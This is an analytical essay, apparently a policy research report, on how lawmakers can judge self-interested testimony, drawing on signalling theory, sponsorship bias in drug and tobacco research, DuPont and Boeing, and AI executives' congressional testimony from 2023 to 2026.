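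Rappoport proved a general version of this for many kinds of evidence. The more evidence an audience thinks a witness has, the less favourably it treats that witness after any given disclosure, whatever the audience's own preferences. An interested witness therefore always prefers to seem to have less evidence. Rappoport compares this to the "CSI effect", the finding that jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence, because they expect the prosecution to have more. Similarly, a senator will be more suspicious of a missing test if they know that the AI developer routinely runs it. Otherwise, they may not notice that it is missing.

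The problem gets worse when a company has many pieces of evidence. Rappoport describes earlier models in which each piece is either good or bad and, under mild assumptions, the witness shows all the good pieces and hides all the bad ones. If a company publishes 30 favourable results, a legislator needs to know whether it ran 30 tests or 60.

Disclosure can also harm the company. In the example, a company with a 2 can gain at most one point by publishing. If publishing would reveal a trade secret or help hackers, and the harm to the company outweighs the extra point, it will keep quiet. The audience can then no longer assume that silence means a 1. Safety evidence often has this problem, since a full description of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could teach someone else to do it. A company with poor results can therefore plausibly claim that it needs secrecy, because companies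 sometimes do.

A decision-maker also needs to know what the company wants them to believe. An AI developer may want a regulator to think its model is harmless, and investors to think it is powerful enough to be dangerous. A legislator who can't tell which audience the company cares about more doesn't know which result it would want to hide, and so has no obvious worst case to assume.

Finally, the audience may be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game much like the example above. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The other player then guessed the number and earned more if the guess was accurate, while the player with the secret earned more if the guess was high.

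If unravelling had worked, the players who knew the secret number would have revealed it every time, except perhaps when it was 1. Instead, they revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough when a number was withheld. The players with the secret predicted this correctly on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected the guessers to do. They therefore seem to have hidden bad numbers because they expected it to work.

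The guessers trusted too much when they did not get repeated feedback. This is worrying for legislatures, since a senator may learn what a company left out only years later, or never. Senators have staff and much more at stake than laboratory players, so the experiment doesn't show how often they make this mistake. But it does show that people can misread silence even in a game with five numbers and simple rules, and a hearing on AI is much harder to follow.

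### When a second witness helps

If one witness hides something, another may reveal it. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this in 1986, again assuming that witnesses can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of that work, the condition for learning everything is that, whatever the truth is, at least one witness wants it known. Suppose one company profits if a model looks safe and another profits if it looks dangerous. If both have all the test results, one will publish whatever the other hides.

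Hearing from opposing witnesses helps unsophisticated decision-makers most. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that Milgrom and Roberts distinguish a sophisticated decision-maker, who draws conclusions from a witness's silence, from an unsophisticated one, who learns only what a witness presents. Opposing witnesses make the unsophisticated decision-maker more likely to get the information. A legislator who is bad at interpreting silence should therefore be especially keen to hear from both sides.

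AI hearings often have no witness who both knows a damaging fact and wants to reveal it. A company's rivals would be happy to publish its bad test results, but they don't have them. There are also facts that no company wants known. If every leading developer relied on the same safeguard and each had found that it often failed, a panel of five fierce competitors might never mention the failures.

*A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, considers experts whose claims can't be verified and who face no penalty for lying ("cheap talk"). A decision-maker consults two experts in turn. Both know the truth, and the second hears what the first says. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker does at least as well by consulting only the less biased one. Suppose both want strict rules. If the less biased expert says that the risk is low, the other will disagree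 whether or not the risk is low, so the decision-maker learns nothing from the disagreement.

If two experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. A single round of testimony still won't reveal everything, but Krishna and Morgan found that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can. Hearings usually allow little rebuttal, since committee members take turns asking questions and may never ask one witness about another's claim.

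Agreement between similar witnesses can easily mislead, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose five companies give the profitable warning from the start of this section. If each decided independently, a legislator could multiply five ratios of 1.5 to get 7.6, and belief in the danger would rise from 20% to about 65%. But if the same incentive or trade association leads all five to speak together, the ratio for the whole group is still 1.5, and belief should rise only to 27%. Real companies are between these two cases. They share many incentives, but unlike Krishna and Morgan's experts, they have tested different models, so the fifth company may know something that the other four don't.

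Opposing witnesses are also less useful when they can distort evidence. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) models two equally informed witnesses who want opposite decisions and can misreport the facts, with larger penalties for bigger lies. The model has equilibria in which the decision-maker always learns enough to choose correctly, but they depend on beliefs that Vaccari considers implausible. In the more plausible equilibria, each witness sometimes lies. The decision-maker is most likely to learn the truth when it is extreme, because so much then depends on the decision. When the witnesses' reports support opposite decisions, at least one witness is misreporting.

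In Vaccari's symmetric case, where both witnesses have similar stakes, would lose about as much by lying, and start with no advantage, a legislator does best to follow whichever witness makes the more extreme report, rather than split the difference. This would be a bad rule for AI policy, where a company with billions of dollars at stake may face a small non-profit. The company could tell a much bigger lie and still come out ahead, so the decision-maker should demand more proof from it.

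Vaccari also compares adversarial courts, which rely on the two sides to present evidence, with inquisitorial courts, which investigate for themselves. Hyun Song Shin had earlier found that adversarial courts are always better if the evidence is fully verifiable, but Vaccari showed that inquisitorial courts can be better if it isn't. For legislators, this suggests that having a critic testify alongside the company is a good remedy for hidden documents but a weaker one for claims that nobody can check. Those claims may require a government investigator.

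### Why advocates look harder

The witnesses discussed so far already have their evidence, but someone has to find it first. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that biased investigators can be better at this than a neutral one. Their argument depends on what the decision-maker can reward. It is easier to verify which decision was made than how hard someone looked for evidence, so rewards tend to depend on the decision.

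Suppose there may be evidence for a policy and evidence against it, and a search for either has a 50% chance of success. A neutral investigator gets a bonus if the evidence changes the decision in either direction. Looking only for evidence in favour gives a 50% chance of the bonus. Looking for both also gives a 50% chance, because the investigator gets nothing if both searches fail, or if both succeed and the findings cancel out. The investigator therefore doesn't do the second search, since it takes work without making the bonus more likely.

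Now suppose that two advocates each get a bonus only if the decision goes their way. Each wins only if its own search succeeds and the other's fails, so it has a 25% chance of winning if it searches and none if it doesn't. If the bonus is large enough, both will search, and the decision-maker will see both kinds of evidence.

Beniers and colleagues added the possibility that advocates find evidence at different times. If one finds something early, the other may see little chance of winning and give up. One solution is to have them search in turn, as when a spending ministry makes the case for a larger budget and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut it. The decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first one found. Searching in turn is cheaper, but it either takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

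The best theoretical argument for letting companies testify as open partisans is that a company may look harder than any neutral body would for evidence that its model is safe. But the argument requires an opposing advocate with similar access and enough reason to search. In AI, the companies have the models, the data and the money, and nobody pays their opponents a bonus for winning. Beniers and colleagues also assume that advocates can't forge or conceal what they find, but a company can easily do either with the results of an internal test.

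### Costly signals

A company can also back up a claim with a costly signal, an action that wouldn't be worth taking unless the claim were true. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973, using education as an example. If able people find a degree easier to get, employers can treat it as evidence of ability, even if the students learned nothing useful.

Suppose a company says its new model is safe. To avoid a three-month delay that would cost it $125 million in sales, it offers to pay $1 billion if an independent evaluator finds a specified dangerous ability in the model within a year. If the company thinks the chance of this is 2%, the offer has an expected cost of $20 million, much less than the delay. If it thinks the chance is 30%, the expected cost is $300 million, and it would rather accept the delay. The two options cost the same at 12.5%, so a regulator who receives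 the offer learns that the company puts the chance below that.

An expensive action can signal that a company's safety claim is true if the action would cost more when the claim is false. Many expensive actions don't meet this condition. A company that spends $60 million a year on a safety department spends that much whether or not its latest model is safe. The spending would still be a signal if only a company with safe models could expect to earn it back, for example because customers would eventually discover which models were unsafe. But if the department also attracts talented staff and reassures customers who never check its work, a company with unsafe models might spend just as much.

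Some costs are smaller than they look because the company gets the money back, for example when a rule sends it competitors' customers. A company may also support a strict bill that it expects to fail, or ask for a rule whose costs fall mostly on chipmakers. It gives up little when it promises to stop work if a danger appears, and it can break the promise later if nobody can enforce it.

To tell a real cost from an apparent one, a legislator has to ask what the company would have done if its claim were false. Suppose a company delays a model and says that it is too dangerous to release. If the company was also short of the computing power to serve customers, it might have delayed even if the model were safe, and called the delay caution. The delay is then weak evidence of danger, however much money the company lost in sales.

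Financial signals work badly for the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe would bankrupt a company, its promise to pay $1 trillion is worth no more than a promise to hand over everything it owns. They are more useful for events that are likely enough to affect the company's plans and small enough for it to survive, such as a failed test.

### Where the models fit AI badly

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the firm knows the risk exactly. AI companies often don't, especially with future models, and honesty can't make up for this. Suppose a company always reports what it believes, and it believes there is a danger 70% of the time when there is one and 30% of the time when there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so its warning should raise a legislator's belief from 20% to only 37%. Costly signals have the same limit, because they reveal what a company believes, which may be wrong.

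The models also assume that the decision-maker wants to know the truth. Ban and colleagues' evidence on how chairs choose witnesses suggests that committees often want support for a position they have already taken. A chair who wants such support may not ask a company about what it left out, and may not invite a witness who could supply the missing information.

Most of the models cover a single encounter, while companies testify repeatedly. Repetition could make them more honest, since a company caught lying will find it harder to persuade people next time. But reputation works only if someone eventually checks the claims. A company may also find it worthwhile to be accurate on small matters so that people believe a false claim about a large one. Reputation also restrains a company less if it expects one decision to determine whether it survives.

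A single number for bias is too simple, because a company's interests differ from the public's more on some questions than on others. An AI developer and a regulator both want to stop criminals from stealing the weights of its most capable model, so the bias b is small when the company describes how thieves might get in. They may disagree much more about whether the company's security is good enough to allow a release, and about who should pay to improve it. A legislator could reasonably believe most of what a chief executive says about the threat but very little of what they say about the company's defences.

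## How far have financial stakes distorted safety evidence in other industries?

In medicine and the courts, researchers have measured how experts with a financial stake behave by comparing them with experts who had no stake or the opposite one.

### Drug trials

Companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, examines whether the source of funding affects the findings. It covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies with others. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, still had the 2017 version on its website in August 2026.

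Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 in every 100 company-sponsored studies would. They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. They had only four papers on harms, and their estimate was so imprecise that company-sponsored studies could have been anywhere from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable results. The review is therefore good evidence about claims of effectiveness but almost no evidence about claims of safety.

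The company-sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments and kept track of them as well as the other studies did, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checklists for bias miss whatever causes the difference. A legislator's scientific adviser could therefore find no mistake in a company's study and still come away with too favourable a picture.

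Companies may get more favourable results partly because they have better drugs or pay only for trials they expect to succeed, but two other comparisons suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. An earlier version of the Cochrane review, summarised in *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, looked at trials comparing two treatments. Conclusions were 5.9 times as likely to favour the treatment under test when its own maker paid as when the other treatment's maker did. Both sponsors were companies, so a general difference between companies and universities can't explain this.

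The economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. The drugs appeared about 50% more effective when the manufacturer funded the trial, according to Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials* (2024). Kush Dhody, who runs a contract research company, told Drug Discovery News that the result may not hold for other kinds of drugs and that the study doesn't fully capture unpublished trials.

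### Reviews of passive smoking

The author of a review article has more freedom than researchers running a drug trial, who must follow a plan. Reviewing is also closer to testifying, because the author tells an audience what a body of evidence shows. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews published in English between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors graded the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the study was meant to test. Barnes and Bero counted authors as tied to the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or participated in activities it sponsored.

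BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reported that 29 of the 31 reviews of passive smoking by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Barnes and Bero, who analyzed the reviews, found that industry ties were the only factor associated with this conclusion after adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year.

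The BMJ item misread their odds ratio of 88.4 as meaning that authors with industry ties were 88 times more likely to find no harm. They were about seven times as likely, since 94% of them found no harm, compared with 13% of other authors. Odds ratios become much larger than ratios of probabilities when one of the groups is nearly unanimous. This one is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two of the industry's reviews found harm.

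A legislator should have learned little from the industry's reviews of passive smoking. Passive smoking is harmful, but 29 of the 31 reviews (94%) by authors with industry ties concluded that it wasn't. If it were harmless, all 31 might have said so, which puts the likelihood ratio of such a reassurance at no more than 31/29, or about 1.07. That would move a legislator's belief that smoke is harmless from 50% to only about 52%. A reassurance from an independent author could have a ratio as high as 7.5. The same comparison would be worth making for the evidence that companies cite in AI rulemaking.

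Researchers could honestly disagree about secondhand smoke because the added risk to any one person is fairly small. A large European study published in 1998 found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%. More recently, *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke* estimated an increase of 37%, with an uncertainty range from a slight decrease in risk to almost double the risk. Using a deliberately conservative method, it rated the link to lung cancer as weak. An industry can more easily influence conclusions when the evidence is ambiguous, and much of the evidence about AI is at least as ambiguous as the evidence on secondhand smoke.

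Barnes and Bero couldn't show that money changed anybody's mind, because tobacco companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger. Lisa Bero is also the senior author of the Cochrane review, so the two measurements don't come from entirely separate researchers.

### Experts hired by one side

Testing whether being hired changes an expert's judgment requires assigning experts to sides at random. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) used deception to do this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tools for judging how dangerous a sex offender is, and in return the experts agreed to score some case files for a fee.

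Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 108 of the 118 experts came back three weeks later and met a retired lawyer for 15 minutes. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. The experts then scored the same files. The fee was up to $400, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* adds that the experts heard hints of more paid work to come. Only four guessed that the case was invented.

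On the more subjective tool, a psychopathy checklist scored from 0 to 40, prosecution experts gave scores about three points higher on average than defence experts in all three main cases. Murrie and colleagues then paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a court might. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary disagreement would produce in that direction less than 3% of the time. The gap between the two sides was smaller on the other tool, which leaves less to judgment.

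The experts didn't notice this bias in themselves. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to it, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie stressed that most people in the field try to be objective and that some experts in the study showed no bias.

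The experiment found a gap between the two sides, but it had no neutral group, so it can't show which of them moved. Attempts to repeat it have given mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students to the defence, the prosecution or the court, and asked them to judge an accusation of child abuse. The three groups' ratings of the accuser's credibility didn't differ significantly, but the defence group emphasised evidence against the accuser more than the prosecution group did. Having half the participants compare rival explanations in a structured table made no significant difference.

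Choosing the right expert can add to the effect. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would work for the defence in such cases but not the prosecution, and none would work only for the prosecution. These 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for any party. The 42 who refused all such cases also opposed it more strongly than the 140, but by a smaller margin. A prosecutor therefore recruits from a group that many strong opponents have already left. Similarly, if the employees who consider a model unsafe resign from an AI company, those who remain could sincerely testify that it is safe.

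### How the bias gets in

A sponsor can influence research at almost every stage, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the conclusions, as the Cochrane authors explained in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Outsiders rarely see this happen, but tobacco is an exception because American lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* uses these documents to show how the companies influenced research.

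One way companies have distorted safety evidence is by choosing which questions get studied. In 1988 three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which they said would sponsor objective research. Scientists reviewed some of the projects it funded, and 70% of those were about indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Of the projects that tobacco executives approved themselves, almost two-thirds concerned passive smoking, but these mostly measured how much smoke people were exposed to rather than whether it made them ill. Such measurements were useful to the companies because they often claimed that people inhaled too little smoke to be harmed.

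Companies can also influence what researchers measure and which results officials consider. For one study of smoke levels in buildings, the tobacco industry's trade association picked where researchers took measurements. Philip Morris later lobbied in Europe for standards under which officials would ignore any risk that less than doubled with exposure. Under those standards, officials would have ignored a 16% increase in lung cancer, however many studies confirmed it.

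Companies can also distort the evidence after the results are in, by choosing which studies to publish. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany in 1970, and company executives decided which of its findings to release. They withheld studies suggesting that the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but the laboratory did publish a study linking lung cancer to green tea. The Cochrane review found no difference in selective reporting between company-sponsored and other studies, but it checked for outcomes missing within studies. That check doesn't detect studies that were never published, which is one reason drug regulators ask for full trial data.

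Lastly, experts can sincerely come to favor the client's side, as many of Murrie's seem to have done. Having the final say over what they write doesn't help much if researchers have come to agree with the sponsor. Universities that take tobacco money sometimes argue that their researchers keep that final say, but *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* challenges this argument with an industry-funded review whose conclusions on passive smoking changed.

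None of these methods requires anyone to write a false sentence, so a law against lying can't prevent them. Asking a company to list every test it planned, including those it abandoned, would expose some selective publication but not sincere drift. The remedy for drift is to have someone else judge the same evidence.

### The tobacco executives

On 14 April 1994 the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive, and each said he believed it was not.

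Members of Congress already had reason to doubt the tobacco companies' testimony that nicotine wasn't addictive, because the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1988 that it was. The testimony looked much worse within weeks, when newspapers reported on leaked papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, whose general counsel had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive. The subcommittee also heard from Victor DeNoble, a former Philip Morris scientist who had shown that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. Philip Morris had stopped him from publishing the work.

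The Justice Department investigated the executives but never charged them with perjury. They had testified about what they believed, which is hard to disprove. The agreement among all seven didn't mean much, since they all had the same reason to agree.

The tobacco industry also funded researchers who served as witnesses. Bero quotes a 1978 memo by a Brown & Williamson lawyer describing projects designed to find scientists who might testify "in lawsuits or in a legislative forum". Six researchers funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research later testified at government hearings, and all their submitted statements supported the industry. Witnesses told numerous agencies about one of the centre's studies, which reported that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking. A congressional subcommittee later found that the study's data had been altered and fabricated.

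Even so, some of the industry's criticisms were correct. When it attacked the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of passive smoking, the agency accepted the valid points and revised its report. Bero thinks this improved the report, though the volume of industry comments probably delayed it.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont called the theory unproven and promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it didn't say what evidence would be enough.

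DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for more than a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the following year DuPont supported international limits. By then it had commercial reasons to do so. Substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were still freely available. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected an advantage over its competitors because it was good at developing new chemicals, had made some progress on substitutes, and could earn more from them. An international agreement would also bind foreign producers, unlike an American law.

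DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also fallen over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced before the end of the month that it would stop making CFCs.

CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995 for their work on the problem. DuPont may well have backed limits on CFCs to raise its rivals' costs, but legislators didn't have to decide whether to trust the company, because they could learn about the danger from scientists who sold neither CFCs nor substitutes.

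They did depend on the company to tell them whether anything could replace CFCs. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. When a company says that no alternative exists, that may be true partly because the company has stopped looking for one.

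### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their own planes. At Boeing, employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf did this work. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down in response to false readings from a single faulty sensor.

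In September 2020, an investigation by the House Transportation Committee's majority staff found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

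Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the 737 MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, so it had a financial reason to describe MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, as a small change to an existing system. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

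The arrangement gave Boeing, which had a financial stake in the outcome, part of the job of checking its own safety claims. It had some logic, because Boeing's engineers knew the plane better than the FAA's did. The FAA's response to the evidence it did have was also a problem. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed three months later.

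### What regulators could have checked

| Company's position | Was it true? | What outsiders could check at the time | What the company kept to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco executives, 1994: nicotine is not addictive | No | Published research and the Surgeon General's 1988 report | Its own animal experiments and legal memos |
| DuPont, from 1986: the world should limit CFCs | Yes, the danger was real | Published chemistry and government measurements of ozone | The likely cost and timing of substitutes |
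| Boeing, to 2017: pilots could cope with an MCAS failure | No | Little, unless the FAA ran its own simulator tests | The 2012 test result |

In these cases, the best sign that a company's testimony was reliable was agreement from people without a stake who had their own evidence. They agreed with the companies about ozone but disagreed about nicotine. There was hardly any independent evidence about MCAS, which the FAA could have treated as a reason to run a test itself. It also had the legal power to ask for every simulator result involving a failure of the system.

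Financial interest alone would have been a poor guide to whether a company's testimony was accurate. DuPont stood to profit both when it resisted limits and when it supported them, and it was closer to the truth the second time. Confidence would have been no better a guide, since the tobacco executives were wrong even though they were unanimous and under oath. Legislators would have learned more by asking what evidence would change the company's mind. DuPont promised to respond to "reputable evidence", which let it decide for itself when the evidence was good enough. If it had named a specific loss of ozone in advance, legislators could have held it to that.

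### What this evidence leaves out

These signs are easy to spot in hindsight, and these cases are well known because something went badly wrong or the stakes were global. Thousands of true reassurances never became famous. Most planes that manufacturers help to certify don't crash, so a legislator can't use the 737 MAX to estimate how often such certifications mislead. Bero points out that the tobacco industry's internal documents became public only through lawsuits, and that comparable records aren't available for most industries. Without such records, it's hard to tell whether an industry behaved better or just wasn't caught.

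Most of this evidence also concerns reassurances, since drug companies, tobacco companies and Boeing all wanted people to think their products worked or were safe. Murrie's experiment is the main exception. Experts hired by the prosecution had a reason to exaggerate danger, and they gave offenders higher risk scores than experts hired by the defence did. The experiment is the best measurement here of how a stake affects warnings, though scoring an offender from a file is very different from forecasting what a future AI model might do. The drug trials paid for by a competitor come closest to measuring how a stake affects accusations.

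DuPont is the only company here that supported limits on its own product for profit, and the danger it pointed to was real. One case can't show how often such warnings are accurate. Companies may seldom exaggerate dangers, since frightening customers is usually bad for business, but false warnings would also be harder to find than false reassurances. If a company persuades a government to adopt a needless rule, nobody is injured, there may be no lawsuit to expose its internal documents, and the absence of a disaster can look like proof that the rule worked.

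## What have AI companies told lawmakers, and have they acted on it?

Most of an AI company's testimony is public, so finding out whether its advice has changed is much easier than finding out what tobacco companies believed, which took leaked memos and lawsuits. A change can be honest, since a company that learns something new ought to change its advice. But companies also change their advice when their business changes or another party takes power, so a legislator should ask what the company learned between giving the old advice and the new.

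### OpenAI on government approval

In May 2023 Senator Kennedy asked Altman for two or three rules in plain English. According to a transcript of the hearing, Altman wanted the licensing agency, "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", and audits by independent experts. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models didn't need licences, and that licensing was for the far more powerful systems he expected later. He also said he had no equity in OpenAI, which removed one personal motive, but he was still speaking for a company with a great deal at stake.

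On 8 May 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its Republican chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Cruz had asked about approval by the government, although Lima-Strong summarised the answer as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release. Altman was now rejecting the kind of rule he had proposed in 2023, though he also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation wasn't enough and that "some policy is good".

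His reason, he told Schatz, was that he had grown more afraid of rules going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He later complained that OpenAI's new products reached the EU late because of the long process there. That is real evidence about the drawbacks of requiring approval. But in 2023 he had argued that licences would become necessary as models grew more powerful, and by 2025 models had grown more powerful. He didn't explain to Cruz or Schatz why that argument no longer held.

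Changed interests and politics better explain the reversal. Cruz had opened the hearing by saying that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported the previous administration's approach. OpenAI also wanted the government's help with electricity, permits and chips for Stargate, its $500 billion data centre project. Three days before the hearing, it had announced that it would replace its limits on investors' profits with ordinary shares. Altman had presented those limits to senators as "binding legal commitments" in his 2023 written statement. Without them, investors stood to gain more from each month sooner that a model reached the market. Altman was fairly open about his interest, telling senators in 2025, "obviously I'm talking my book a little bit".

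thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was trying to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". thezvi is a blogger who wants stronger rules. Fortune (2025) was more generous, and pointed out that the hearing was about winning a race with China, so Altman was answering different questions. But OpenAI's partner Microsoft had moved the same way. It proposed licences for the most capable models in May 2023, and its president, Brad Smith, warned the 2025 hearing against "pre-approval requirements". Both companies may have learned the same lesson from Europe, but they also faced the same chair and had similar products to sell.

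The hearing shows that a panel of companies may leave a mistake uncorrected when it suits them. Both houses of California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models, and the governor had vetoed it. Cruz said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated". All four witnesses answered the question that followed, and none of them corrected him. OpenAI had opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government.

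Altman was back in Washington in June 2026. Citing people familiar with his message, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was urging Congress not to require federal approval before a model's release. He instead wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists who understood cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to the report. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test their models for up to 30 days before release.

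Under Altman's plan, the government would know more about dangerous models but still couldn't stop them. A company that expected to fail competent tests would have less reason to ask for better testers, so the request is somewhat reassuring, though it would be more so if failing had a consequence.

### Anthropic's requests have become stricter

In July 2023, Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee as Altman. His main warning was that within two to three years, AI systems might be able to give many more people the knowledge they lack to carry out a large biological attack. He asked for tighter security in the chip supply chain, testing and auditing of new models, and funding for research on measuring what models can do.

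Legislators can check a forecast that has a date, which makes it more useful to them than Altman's remark that things could "go quite wrong". In May 2025, shortly before the period Amodei had named, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards, saying it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. This fits the forecast, but Anthropic both made the forecast and judged the result, and it hadn't confirmed that the model could give this help.

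Anthropic was cautious about binding rules at first. In 2024 it asked California to weaken SB 1047, partly so that the state could penalise developers only once harm had occurred or was imminent. It then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but it wasn't certain. In 2025 it supported SB 53 and opposed a federal proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Jack Clark told a House committee that June that the government should test models for national security risks and tighten controls on chip exports. By June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

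Amodei says he is asking for more because the evidence of danger has grown. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. This explanation fits the timing of his requests, but so does a commercial one, because a strict rule would have taken a larger share of Anthropic's revenue in 2024 than in 2026, when the company was much bigger.

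Two things favour Amodei's explanation. Anthropic kept asking for rules in 2025, when the administration was hostile to them and OpenAI was asking for fewer, so it wasn't simply following the party in power. A power to block dangerous models would also probably affect Anthropic's models before those of smaller competitors. Neither point proves him right, because OpenAI saw similar progress in its own models between 2023 and 2025 and drew the opposite conclusion about approval.

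### Nvidia

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has mostly argued for fewer limits. Its chief scientist, William Dally, told the Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because algorithms are widely published and anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. He also called uncontrollable general-purpose AI science fiction.

Dally's argument that nobody can contain AI suited Nvidia, because it weakens the case for restricting chips. The argument is only partly right. People can easily copy a published model, but training a new frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which are expensive and much harder to move in secret. Dally's point therefore applies to models that already exist, but is little help in judging whether governments can slow down the next ones.

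Nvidia has been more consistent than OpenAI. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American export controls on chips a failure. But Nvidia's interest in selling chips hasn't changed either, so legislators shouldn't give it much credit for consistency.

### Did senators take their ideas from companies?

Amodei, Dally and Altman all appeared in a series of six hearings on AI oversight that one Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six, which had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The study describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but its list of witnesses is more mixed:

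| How Leach classified the witness | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and another field | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Of the 21 witnesses, 13 came from industry if former employees are included, and eight if only people labeled as industry and nothing else are counted. Elsewhere, the study puts industry's share at 10 of 16 without explaining the smaller total. Three of the eight ran small companies and testified about election deepfakes, so their interests were quite different from OpenAI's.

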